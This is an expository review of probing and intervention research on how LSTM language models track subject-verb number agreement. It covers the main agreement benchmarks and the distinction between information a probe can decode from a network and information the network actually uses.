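# Diagnostic classifiers and hidden-state interventions on recurrent language models

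## Number agreement, LSTM language models and the difference between decodable and used

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. A recurrent language model processes the text one word at a time. After each word, it updates a fixed-size set of numbers called its state and computes the next probabilities from that state. Between 2016 and 2021, linguists and computer scientists used a small point of English grammar, the choice between "is" and "are", to find out what such states contain. One of their tools was the diagnostic classifier, or probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the sentence, such as whether its subject is plural, from the network's internal numbers. Another was the intervention, in which researchers change those numbers while the network is running to see whether its predictions change as well.

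Diagnostic classifiers and interventions can give conflicting results. A classifier may recover the subject's number from the hidden state almost without error while the network picks its verb on some other basis. A recurring question in this literature is therefore whether a network uses the information that researchers can read from it. Number agreement is a convenient test case because the verb can only be singular or plural, and the grammar nearly always determines which is correct.

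### The keys to the cabinet

In English, number agreement means that a present-tense verb matches its subject in being singular or plural, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Other words can come between the two. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", four words back, rather than with "cabinet", the word right before it. A noun such as "cabinet", which comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number, is called an attractor.

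Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used such sentences to test neural networks because no simple rule about word order gets all of them right. "Agree with the nearest noun" fails on the cabinet example. "Agree with the first noun" works there and on "The toys of the boy", but it fails on the other half of a pair they constructed, "The toys that the boy", where the next verb agrees with "boy" (as in "the toys that the boy likes"). Any number of words can also come between the subject and its verb, which rules out any model that sees only a fixed window of recent words. People sometimes get agreement wrong too. Linzen and colleagues cite 1991 work by Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller on such attraction errors, which people make much more often when the attractor is plural.

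Testing a language model on number agreement requires no extra training. The researcher feeds it "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The model passes on that sentence if P(are) is greater than P(is), even if some other word is more probable than both. Researchers disagreed about how often LSTMs pass when an attractor, such as "cabinet" here, comes between the subject and the verb. Early results were poor and later ones much better.

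### How an LSTM can carry a number to the verb

LSTM is short for long short-term memory, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. A layer of an LSTM consists of units, and each unit carries one number, its cell value, from word to word. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, give the standard update in two lines:

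$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $t$ indexes the words, and the circle means elementwise multiplication. The vector $c_t$ is the cell state, which holds the layer's memory. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state, which the layer passes to the rest of the network. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, whose values lie between −1 and 1, is the new content available at the current word.

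The remaining three symbols are gates, multipliers between 0 and 1:

- The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value survives. (The name misleads: a value of 1 keeps everything.)
- The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell.
- The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell value appears in the hidden state, once the tanh function has squeezed it into the range from −1 to 1.

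At every word, the network computes the gates and the candidate from the current input and the previous hidden state. Training sets the weights used in this computation, and no one specifies in advance what each gate should do.

Lakretz and colleagues describe what a single unit would have to do to carry a subject's number unchanged to the verb. The table follows one such unit through the example, using invented values. Positive values stand for plural, and the gates are exactly 0 or 1, which real gates only approach.

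| Word just read | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value | Output gate | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 0 | 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 1 | +0.72 |

At "keys" the unit clears its old content and stores the plural. Over the next words the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays shut, so the stored value does not change. At "cabinet" the candidate is −0.9, a singular noun's value, but the shut input gate multiplies it by zero. The output gate opens at this word because the network must now predict the next one, the verb. The hidden value becomes tanh(0.9), about 0.72. If the unit's outgoing weight is positive for "are" and negative for "is", this raises the probability of "are" relative to "is".

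By the same arithmetic, an attractor can push the unit towards the wrong number. Suppose the forget gate falls to 0.4 and the input gate rises to 0.6 at "cabinet". The cell value becomes 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.18. The unit now weakly encodes a singular, and its contribution favours "is".

The equations allow this simple solution but don't require it. A trained network could instead spread the subject's number over hundreds of units, store it twice, or store it one way at the subject and another way three words later. Researchers have to examine a given network's internals to find out which of these it does.

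### The network that most of the studies share

Much of that work concerns one set of trained weights. For *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) trained language models on Wikipedia text in English, Italian, Hebrew and Russian, and released the models publicly. For each language they took 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), shuffled the sentences and split them eight to one into training and validation sets. The vocabulary holds the 50,000 most frequent words, and a single "unknown" symbol replaces all other tokens.

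The released English model turns each word into a vector of 650 numbers and passes it through two LSTM layers of 650 units each. An output layer then turns the second layer's hidden state into a probability for each of the 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The model was trained only to predict the next word, so no labels marked nouns as plural or verbs as wrong. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained their classifiers on this model's activations, and Lakretz and colleagues analysed its individual units.

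The LSTM has two layers, each with a hidden state and a cell state of 650 numbers, for a total of 2,600. After "cabinet", these numbers are the network's only record of the sentence. They must contain whatever distinguishes "The keys to the cabinet" from "The key to the cabinet", or the model would give both the same verb. This makes the LSTM a good object for this kind of study, since there is only one place to look. A finding from a shared network may be a peculiarity of one training run, but Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held when they retrained the model from other random starting points and with varied settings.

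### Decodable and used

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), a study of the later language model BERT, sorts the research into behavioural, diagnostic and causal work. Behavioural evidence comes from the outputs alone. It shows whether the network gets agreement right and on which sentences it fails, but it can't distinguish two networks that reach the same verbs in different ways. Diagnostic evidence comes from classifiers and shows whether the subject's number is present in the state, in which layer and at which word. Causal evidence comes from interventions, in which the researcher changes part of the state, lets the network run on, and sees whether the verb changes.

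Information is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations better than chance on data it has not seen. It is used if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way expected from that change. A change in the output is not enough by itself, because adding random noise to the state would also cause one. If the network uses the subject's number stored in the state to choose the verb, then changing that number from plural to singular should shift its prediction towards "is".

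A toy state with two coordinates, *a* and *b*, illustrates the difference between decodable and used information. Both coordinates are +1 when the subject is plural and −1 when it is singular, but the output depends only on *a*, with the log of P(are)/P(is) equal to 3*a*. "Are" is therefore about twenty times as probable as "is" after a plural subject, and the odds reverse after a singular one.

A classifier trained on *b* learns to predict "plural" when *b* is positive, and it is right every time. Flipping *b* from +1 to −1 in a plural sentence changes the classifier's prediction to "singular", but the network's odds stay at twenty to one for "are". Flipping *a* instead reverses the odds, while the classifier on *b* still predicts "plural". The subject's number is decodable from either coordinate, but the network uses only the copy in *a*.

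In every sentence *a* equals *b*, so a classifier that sees both coordinates makes the same predictions whether it puts all its weight on *a*, all of it on *b*, or half on each. More data won't expose the difference between the coordinates, so somebody has to set them to different values.

The toy is less artificial than it looks. In the Gulordava network the choice between the two verbs comes down to

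$$\log \frac{P(\text{are})}{P(\text{is})} = (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) \cdot h + \text{constant},$$

where $h$ is the second layer's hidden state after "cabinet" and each $w$ holds the 650 output weights of one verb. At that moment a single direction in a space of 650 dimensions settles the matter. The position along it plays the part of *a*. Any other direction at right angles to it, however neatly it separates plural subjects from singular ones, plays the part of *b*. Earlier in the sentence things are less clear-cut, because the recurrent weights can carry content from one direction into another before the verb arrives.

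Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) published a similar construction in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Their network adds three numbers and has three internal values: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third alone. The output copies the sum of all three and multiplies the other two values by zero. A probe can therefore read the sum of the first two numbers perfectly from a value that has no effect on the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give two general conditions for an edit along some direction to change the output as intended. The state has to differ along that direction between the two kinds of input, and the output has to depend on the state's value along that direction. Coordinate *b* meets the first condition but not the second, and a classifier tests only the first.

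Constructed examples prove that information can be decodable from a network without being used. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, give evidence that this also happens in trained networks, in their case with grammatical number. They trained bidirectional LSTM sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One set was trained only on sentence pairs with singular subjects, so that the subject's number could not help with the task. Classifiers still recovered the number from those encoders with about 79% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 79 to 82% for encoders trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data. The pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with explain part of this result, since random starting vectors lowered accuracy by four to nine points in a separate comparison.

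This is good evidence that a network can hold number information it never needed in training. The evidence is slightly weakened by the automatic labelling behind the filter, which matched the benchmark's own labels for subject number only about 88% of the time, so some plural subjects probably got past the filter. Establishing that the network doesn't use the information would take an intervention, since it could use information it didn't need in training.

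It is trickier to say whether a model can use information that a classifier cannot decode. Lasri and colleagues argue that information has to be extractable before a model can use it, because no later computation can recover what the state does not contain. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, seem to have found an exception in a network that counts objects in images. In its middle layers, copying the activations at one object from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two, although linear classifiers read the count from such activations poorly. In the final layers, the classifiers were over 90% accurate, but the copying did not change the answer. The final-layer result is like coordinate *b*, which was decodable but not used. The middle-layer result doesn't really contradict Lasri and colleagues, because their principle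 concerns what any decoder could extract, and Huang and Chang used linear ones. The activations may also have carried some intermediate signal from which later layers worked out the count. A classifier's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, particularly if the classifier is simple.

In large networks, the split between decodable and used information is rarely as clean as in the toy case. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, breaking the model's activations into thousands of learned features. Removing sixteen features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own sensitivity flipped 13% of its true-or-false answers. Removing sixteen that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing sixteen random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features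 had some effect, but much less than their weight in the probe would suggest.

A claim about whether a network uses *b* also has to specify what it uses *b* for. Suppose *b* doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are" but, through the recurrent weights, affects the choice between "it" and "they" ten words later. An experimenter who scores only the verb will find *b* unused and will be wrong to extend that result to the whole network.

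## Agreement tests on the output of LSTMs

The first large tests of number agreement in LSTMs measured only which verb the networks chose, and they produced opposite results. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word doesn't learn agreement well enough to handle attractors. In 2018, Gulordava and colleagues tested a different LSTM on the same sentences and found that this one did.

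### Over a million verbs from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with a present-tense verb, cut each one off just before the verb, and recorded whether the verb was singular or plural. The original verb supplied the answer, so nobody had to label the sentences by hand. They trained on 9% of these problems and kept 90% for testing, because sentences with several attractors are rare and a small test set would contain too few of them.

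Their main network was an LSTM with 50 units, and predicting the verb's number was its whole job. Once it had read the words before the verb, a logistic regression turned its final state into "singular" or "plural". The network received each common word as an arbitrary index, so it had no way to see that "cabinets" is "cabinet" with an "s" added. It had to learn the number of such nouns from the verbs that followed them. (Rarer words arrived as part-of-speech tags, which do mark number.)

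Averaged over 20 training runs, the network got 0.83% of the test problems wrong. The error rate was this low partly because most of the problems were easy. Linzen and colleagues showed this by training the same kind of network on only the nouns, in their original order. These networks got 4.2% of problems wrong when given common nouns, and 4.5% when also given pronouns and names. The nouns and their order are therefore enough to get about 95% of verbs right, largely because the subject often comes directly before its verb.

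The networks differ much more on sentences with attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate was 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, compared with at most 1.4% when that noun had the same number as the subject. The noun-only networks erred on 40 to 46% of the attractor sentences. With four attractors, the full network erred on 17.6% of sentences and the noun-only networks on up to 84%. Distance alone hardly affected accuracy, even across gaps of up to 15 words, when no other noun stood between the subject and the verb.

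The full network must therefore have used information from the words between the nouns. It seems to have relied heavily on small grammatical words, such as "that", to detect where a relative clause (a clause that modifies a noun) begins. With one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when such a word introduced one, and 25% when the word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are".

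### Next-word prediction and errors above one half

All of these networks were trained to predict the verb's number. Linzen and colleagues also trained a 50-unit LSTM as an ordinary language model and compared the probabilities it assigned to the singular and plural forms of each verb. The wrong form got the higher probability in 6.78% of sentences, an error rate about eight times that of the network trained on number. On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model did worse than chance.

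A model that had simply lost track of the subject would guess between the two verbs and be right half the time. If it scores below chance, something must be pushing it consistently towards the wrong verb. The attractors are the obvious candidates, because every noun between the subject and the verb in these test sentences differs in number from the subject.

The noun-only networks' 84% error rate gives a sense of how strong the push can be. Suppose a network follows the attractors on a share $s$ of the sentences and tosses a coin on the rest. Its error rate is then

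$$s + \frac{1-s}{2},$$

which equals 0.84 when $s$ is 0.68. No real network divides its sentences so neatly, but on this simple model it would be following the attractors about two times in three.

The language model may have done poorly because it was too small for its task, since predicting one of 10,000 words is much harder than choosing between "singular" and "plural". Linzen and colleagues therefore tested a large public model from Google, with two layers of 8,192 units and about a billion parameters. On sentences with one attractor, it made errors 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for their own small language model on the same sentences. With four attractors, it did worse than always answering "singular". They concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal for agreement, and that language models would need more direct training on grammar.

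### Nonce sentences in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues questioned that conclusion and also thought the test was too lenient in one respect. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose the right verb without using grammar, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't.

"Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically" removes cues from meaning by turning real sentences into nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. A program replaces each content word, such as a noun or verb, with a random word of the same grammatical form, and leaves words such as "the" and "for" alone. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last verb must still be "finds" rather than "find" to match "stays", but the meaning no longer favours either form. The idea comes from Noam Chomsky's 1957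 argument that a sentence can be grammatical without being meaningful, and the paper's title refers to his example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

The original sentences came from treebanks, which are collections of grammatically annotated text. Gulordava and colleagues searched them for pairs of word types that always agree in number and kept the cases with at least three words between the two. This gave them two constructions in English, eight in Italian, 18 in Hebrew and 21 in Russian. They made nine nonce versions of each original sentence. They used the same scoring rule as the 2016 work, so a model passed on the example above if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

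They also ran three simpler models. One always chose the more frequent form in the training text. Another, a 5-gram model, estimated each word's probability from counts of sequences of up to five words. The last was an LSTM limited to five words of input at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in English and Italian.

| Model | English, original | English, nonce | Italian, original | Italian, nonce |
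|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent form | 65.9 | 42.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| 5-gram counts | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| Full LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |

In Hebrew, the full LSTM scored 94.7% on original sentences and 80.8% on nonce sentences; in Russian, it scored 96.1% and 88.8%. These are averages over the five best models in each language. Giulianelli and colleagues got 78.1% on the English originals with the released model. On nonce sentences, 5-gram counts did about as well as word frequency alone, so memorised word sequences don't solve the task. The full LSTM lost some accuracy when the sentences had no coherent meaning, but it kept most of its lead.

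Gulordava and colleagues gave the same choices to native speakers of Italian, using all 119 originals and 1,071 nonce sentences. People chose correctly on 94.5% of the originals and 88.4% of the nonce sentences, only two or three points better than the LSTM. They tended to make errors on the same sentences as the model. In a nonce phrase that translates roughly as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the people and the model made "pedestrian" agree with "rules" instead of "orchard".

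Gulordava and colleagues directly challenged the 2016 conclusion by rerunning the older test. They took its sentences with zero to four attractors, removed any that appeared in their own training data, and scored their English language model on the rest. It did far better than the Google model and came close to the 2016 network that had been trained directly on verb number. Size can't explain the improvement over the Google model, which was many times larger. The researchers credited careful tuning but left open which differences mattered. In all four languages, the LSTM variants that were better at predicting words in general were also better at agreement.

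One success is enough to refute the claim that a language model can't learn agreement from next-word prediction. The 2016 results still hold for the models that Linzen and colleagues tested, and a badly tuned language model may well make the verb agree with an attractor instead of its subject.

The English nonce result is less certain than the averages suggest. The English test has only 41 original sentences, so the standard error on a score of 81% is about six percentage points. It also covers only two constructions, and only one of them is subject-verb agreement, with a clause between the subject and the verb ("the girl the boys like is"). The other is agreement between two joined verbs, as in the shuttle example. The published averages imply about 25 sentences of the first kind and 16 of the second.

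On English subject-verb agreement, the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on nonce sentences. On joined verbs it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, apparently because several of the originals were ambiguous. For example, in "if you have any questions or need", "needs" would also be acceptable as a noun. The English average fell only seven points because this rise partly offset the 21-point drop on subject-verb agreement, the construction that matters most here. In Italian, accuracy on the matching construction fell by less than one point, so the evidence that the model tracks grammar without relying on meaning is much stronger there.

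### Rules that work without grammar

Nonce sentences remove the meaning but keep the word order, so a model that always made the verb agree with the first noun would do exactly as well on a nonce version of "The keys to the cabinet" as on the original. If the subject is usually the first noun in the test sentences, a high score may show only that the network has learned this rule. Adhiguna Kuncoro and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, in *The Perils of Natural Behavioral Tests for Unnatural Models*.

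The 2016 results already count against the simplest version of this. The noun-only networks received the nouns in order and could have learned to make the verb agree with the first one, yet they erred on at least 40% of the attractor sentences. The full network did much better, so it must have used more than the order of the nouns. It could still have used a simple rule, such as "ignore a noun that follows a preposition".

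*Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (Linzen and Leonard, 2018) found signs of one such shallow rule. LSTMs were trained to predict verb number, as in the 2016 study, and tested on openings like "The lion that the hungry tigers". The subject of the next verb is "tigers", so that verb should be plural. If "ate" comes next, the subject of the verb after it is "lion", so that verb should be singular.

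When Linzen and Leonard lengthened the relative clause to "the extremely hungry tigers", the networks made more errors before "ate" and fewer after it. In the errors before "ate", they predicted a singular verb to agree with "lion", although they had just read "tigers". Linzen and Leonard attribute both changes to a learned expectation that relative clauses are short. As the clause gets longer, a network with that expectation increasingly treats it as finished, whether or not its verb has appeared.

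People and LSTMs seem to make different agreement errors. Linzen and Leonard asked 384 participants to choose between "is" and "are" after openings that put the attractor, "singers", in a prepositional phrase ("The demo tape from the popular rock singers") or a relative clause ("The demo tape that promoted the rock singers"). The participants made slightly more attraction errors with prepositional phrases, while the networks made many more with relative clauses, where their error rate reached up to 30% with 50 units and 24% with 1,000. In a second experiment, adding another attractor raised the networks' error rate but not the participants'. Similar overall accuracy can evidently come from different ways of processing the sentence. Since these networks were trained on verb number, the results apply only indirectly to language models such as Gulordava's.

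Mitchell and Bowers found in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* that recurrent networks also learn number agreement in sentence structures that occur in no natural language and that people struggle to process. Success on English agreement is therefore poor evidence that a network learned agreement the way a person does.

### Sentences built to break the rules

If a model can use a shortcut to succeed on natural sentences, researchers can test it on sentences written so that the shortcut fails. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) used templates to generate about 350,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. They trained an LSTM with the same size and Wikipedia training text as the one Gulordava and colleagues released. For each pair, the LSTM passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher total probability.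 They also asked people to pick the more acceptable sentence in each pair.

Marvin and Linzen's templates use every combination of singular and plural nouns, so the two nouns differ in number in half of the sentences. A rule that makes the verb agree with the wrong noun therefore scores 50%. The table compares the scores of two such rules, calculated from this design, with the accuracies that Marvin and Linzen report.

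| Example, with the tested verb last | First noun | Nearest noun | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bankers knew the officer smiles | 50 | 100 | 99 | 93 |
| The farmer near the parents smiles | 100 | 50 | 57 | 85 |
| The officers that love the skater smile | 100 | 50 | 56 | 88 |
| The farmer that the parents love swims | 100 | 50 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love | 50 | 100 | 84 | 78 |

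Marvin and Linzen point out that the LSTM can't simply be making the verb agree with the first noun, because that rule would have scored 50% on sentences like the bankers example, where the LSTM scored 99%. But this is weak evidence that it learned the grammatical rule. On the three constructions where the first-noun rule would have been perfect, the LSTM was barely better than chance, and overall its scores look more like those of the nearest-noun rule.

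The LSTM's accuracy doesn't match the nearest-noun rule once the sentences are split by number. In sentences like "The authors that the minister likes laugh", a model that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would be right whenever the two nouns had the same number and wrong whenever they differed. The LSTM was right 83% of the time when both nouns were singular but only 50% when both were plural, although neither case has an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject). With a plural subject and a singular attractor, accuracy fell to 18%.

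Marvin and Linzen interpret this as a default preference for singular verbs. In the 18% case, both the default and the attractor favor a singular verb, so not all of that failure is due to the attractor. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) split the predictions of Gulordava's model into contributions from different parts of the input and also found default reasoning, which *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method* (2021) describes as a strong bias for singular verbs.

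Nearly the same network scored 81% on one English test and close to 50% on parts of another. Marvin and Linzen suspect that their sentences are harder than those in the small treebank. Vocabulary probably contributes as well. In the simplest sentences, with one noun and no attractor, their LSTM was always right on "is" and "are" but right only 60% of the time on "swims". Scoring whole sentences may also have lowered its results, since it usually gave the grammatical verb the higher probability even in the hard relative clauses. Constructed sentences can rule out a specific shortcut, but the scores depend a good deal on which words and which probabilities the experimenter compares. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) recounts how Lakretz and colleagues later investigated the shortcut question inside the network and found a circuit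 that carries number across long gaps.

### Agreement in current language models

Most current language models are Transformers, which can access all the earlier words directly instead of carrying a fixed-size state forward. The best of them make few errors on ordinary agreement. The broadest test, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), has more than 128,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages, generated from annotated text. The pairs test agreement in person and gender as well as number.

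*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) evaluates recent open-weight models on this benchmark. The base version of Gemma 4 31B preferred the grammatical sentence in 98.86% of pairs, averaged over the seven languages with the most web text, including English. Qwen 3.5 35B reached 97.91%. Further training to follow instructions lowered these scores to 91.79% and 96.96%. For the 36 languages with the least web text, no model tested averaged above 69%.

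Accuracy also depends on how the models are tested. Chen and Jumelet asked them directly which of two sentences was grammatical, instead of comparing the sentences' probabilities. Across all 101 languages, the average accuracy for the largest base model in each of six families fell from 81.85% to 70.06%. Llama 3 8B dropped from 80.88% to 54.51%, close to chance. A model can evidently give grammatical sentences higher probability and still fail to identify them when asked.

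Scores near 99% partly reflect how easy the test is. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls MultiBLiMP fairly simple and notes that small models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages. MultiBLiMP's pairs come from naturally occurring sentences, and Linzen and colleagues had already found that most agreement in such sentences requires little knowledge of grammar.

According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), models appear to struggle with agreement in complex structures that people also find difficult, perhaps because they rely on narrower patterns than a general rule. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) compared Transformers' predictions with human reading. All the models correctly predicted the basic effect of agreement. However, all but two also predicted that an attractor would make an ungrammatical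 verb easier to read after a plural subject, which the human data did not show.

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (Studdiford and Misra, 2026) extends the idea behind nonce sentences to invented nouns. A nonce sentence puts familiar nouns in unlikely contexts, but the model has still seen each of those nouns with singular or plural verbs in training. Studdiford and Misra added two invented nouns to Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts images as well as text, and trained only the vectors that represent them. The captions were the same for both nouns, so only the pictures, which showed either one imaginary creature or several, indicated which noun was plural.

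The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions then chose the right verb for the invented nouns more often than chance, even with three attractors between the noun and the verb, though accuracy fell as attractors were added. This is stronger evidence than the nonce sentences provided that a model can have a general category of number, separate from its experience of particular nouns with particular verbs. The evidence comes from two small models of one family, so it doesn't show how common the ability is, and it doesn't directly apply to LSTMs.

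### Different mechanisms behind the same verbs

Tests on outputs can eliminate any rule that gives a wrong answer in the test set, but they can't distinguish between two mechanisms that always give the same answers. Such a pair is easy to construct when verbs are singular by default.

Suppose network A uses the coordinate *a* from the earlier toy example, which is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and sets the log-odds of "are" over "is" to 3*a*. Network B marks only plurals, storing a value *b* that is 2 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one, and sets the log-odds to 3*b* − 3. Both networks give log-odds of +3 for plural subjects and −3 for singular ones, or odds of about twenty to one for the correct verb. They would score the same on every sentence of every test in this section.

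The two networks represent singular subjects differently. Network A stores a value for the singular, while network B stores nothing and produces "is" because of the constant −3. Setting the stored value to zero just before the verb distinguishes them. Network A then gives even odds for "is", and network B gives odds of twenty to one, whatever the subject was.

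## Reading number from hidden states with diagnostic classifiers

A diagnostic classifier would not tell networks A and B apart either, because it could read the subject's number perfectly from both. But it can show where in the network the number is present, and at which words, which the choice of verb does not reveal. A network that gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" may have failed to encode the plural at "keys", or it may have encoded the plural and lost it at "cabinet". The hidden states after "keys" distinguish these cases, because they contain the plural only in the second.

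### Training a classifier on stored activations

The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher takes a trained network and freezes its weights, so that nothing later in the experiment can change it.
2. The network processes a set of sentences. The researcher stores its activations after every word, for example the 650 numbers of the second layer's hidden state.
3. The researcher labels each stored vector with the property of interest. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the vector after every word gets the label "plural".
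4. A small classifier learns to predict the labels from the vectors.
5. The network processes new sentences, and the researcher counts how often the classifier predicts their labels correctly.

The usual choice for the small classifier is logistic regression. Given a hidden state $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. A score $w \cdot h + b$ of 2 becomes a probability of 0.88 for "plural", and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The prediction switches from one number to the other where the score is zero.

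In this formula, the log-odds of plural over singular are $w \cdot h + b$, which has the same form as the network's log-odds of "are" over "is". But the network learned its output weights by predicting words, while the researcher fits $w$ to labels that were not part of the network's training.

Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) proposed the method under this name in *Diagnostic Classifiers*. Other groups were developing similar methods at about the same time. The Amsterdam researchers later noted the resemblance to work by Adi and colleagues and by Gelderloos and Chrupała, and Lakretz and colleagues add Alain and Bengio.

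Much of the earlier work on recurrent networks relied on plotting the activity of single units and looking for patterns, which can reveal, for example, a unit that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. But nobody can inspect thousands of sentences by eye, and a plot of one unit can't show information that many units carry jointly. A classifier takes a weighted sum over all the units, so it can recover the length of a sentence whether that information is held in one unit or spread across fifty. Veldhoen and colleagues kept the classifier linear so that it would read out information already in the hidden states rather than compute something new.

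### Nested arithmetic as a first test

The first test case for diagnostic classifiers was arithmetic, where researchers can specify in advance what a network should keep track of. *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) reports the full study. The network reads an expression such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time, including the brackets, and must output its value, which is 2 in this example. The expressions use numbers from −10 to 10 and only two operators, plus and minus.

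The network was a 15-unit GRU (gated recurrent unit). GRUs are similar to LSTMs but simpler, with two kinds of gate and no separate cell state. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 such networks, each on 15,000 expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and tested them on expressions with up to nine. Most of the networks generalized to the unfamiliar lengths, and their error grew slowly as the expressions got longer. The researchers applied the diagnostic classifiers to the best network.

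Hupkes and colleagues considered two procedures that the network might have learned. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the value so far and the pending operator, then starts again from zero. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and combines the results. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It stores no intermediate values, but it must keep track of signs because a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside.

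In the doctoral thesis *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) works through both strategies on the expression ( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) ), which equals −1.

| Symbol just read | Recursive value | Cumulative total | Sign for the next number (cumulative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | + |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | + |
| − | 5 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
| ( | 0 | 5 | − |
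| 2 | 2 | 3 | − |
| − | 2 | 3 | + |
| 3 | −1 | 6 | + |
| ) | −1 | 6 | − |
| + | −1 | 6 | − |
| 7 | 6 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | − |
| ) | −1 | −1 | + |

After the "3", a network that follows the recursive strategy should hold −1, the value of 2 − 3. One that follows the cumulative strategy should hold 6, because it has subtracted 2 from 5 and then added 3. It adds the 3 because the minus signs outside and inside the bracket cancel.

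Each column of values supplies the labels for one classifier. Because the labels are quantities rather than categories, the "classifier" outputs $w \cdot h + b$ directly. Hupkes and colleagues compared the predictions with the correct values over 5,000 expressions of nine numbers and found a correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative totals and 0.52 for the recursive values. Another classifier predicted the cumulative sign with 98 to 100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers and 93% on expressions of nine.

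The gap between 0.95 and 0.52 is informative because the two strategies often require the hidden state to hold very different values. In the expression above, the two columns of values have a correlation of about −0.08, so a state that held only one of them would be nearly useless for predicting the other. In other expressions, such as ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ), the columns are identical because both strategies go through 2, −1 and 6. Some of the 0.52 would therefore appear even if the network followed only the cumulative strategy.

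The evidence for the cumulative strategy comes from the symbols in the middle of an expression. The values at the end do little to distinguish the two strategies, because both finish with the correct answer. Since the network's output layer is linear, any network that answers correctly must hold the answer in a form that a linear classifier can read.

The classifiers for the cumulative strategy did extremely well on left-branching expressions, such as ( ( 5 − 2 ) − 3 ), where the opening brackets come together at the start. They did badly on right-branching ones, such as ( 5 − ( 2 − 3 ) ), where the closing brackets come together at the end. The 2016 paper treats this as expected because right-branching expressions demand more memory. The 2017 paper calls it inconsistent with the strategy, which seems correct. In a right-branching expression, no bracket closes until the last number has arrived,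 so the cumulative strategy never has to retrieve a stored sign to process another number.

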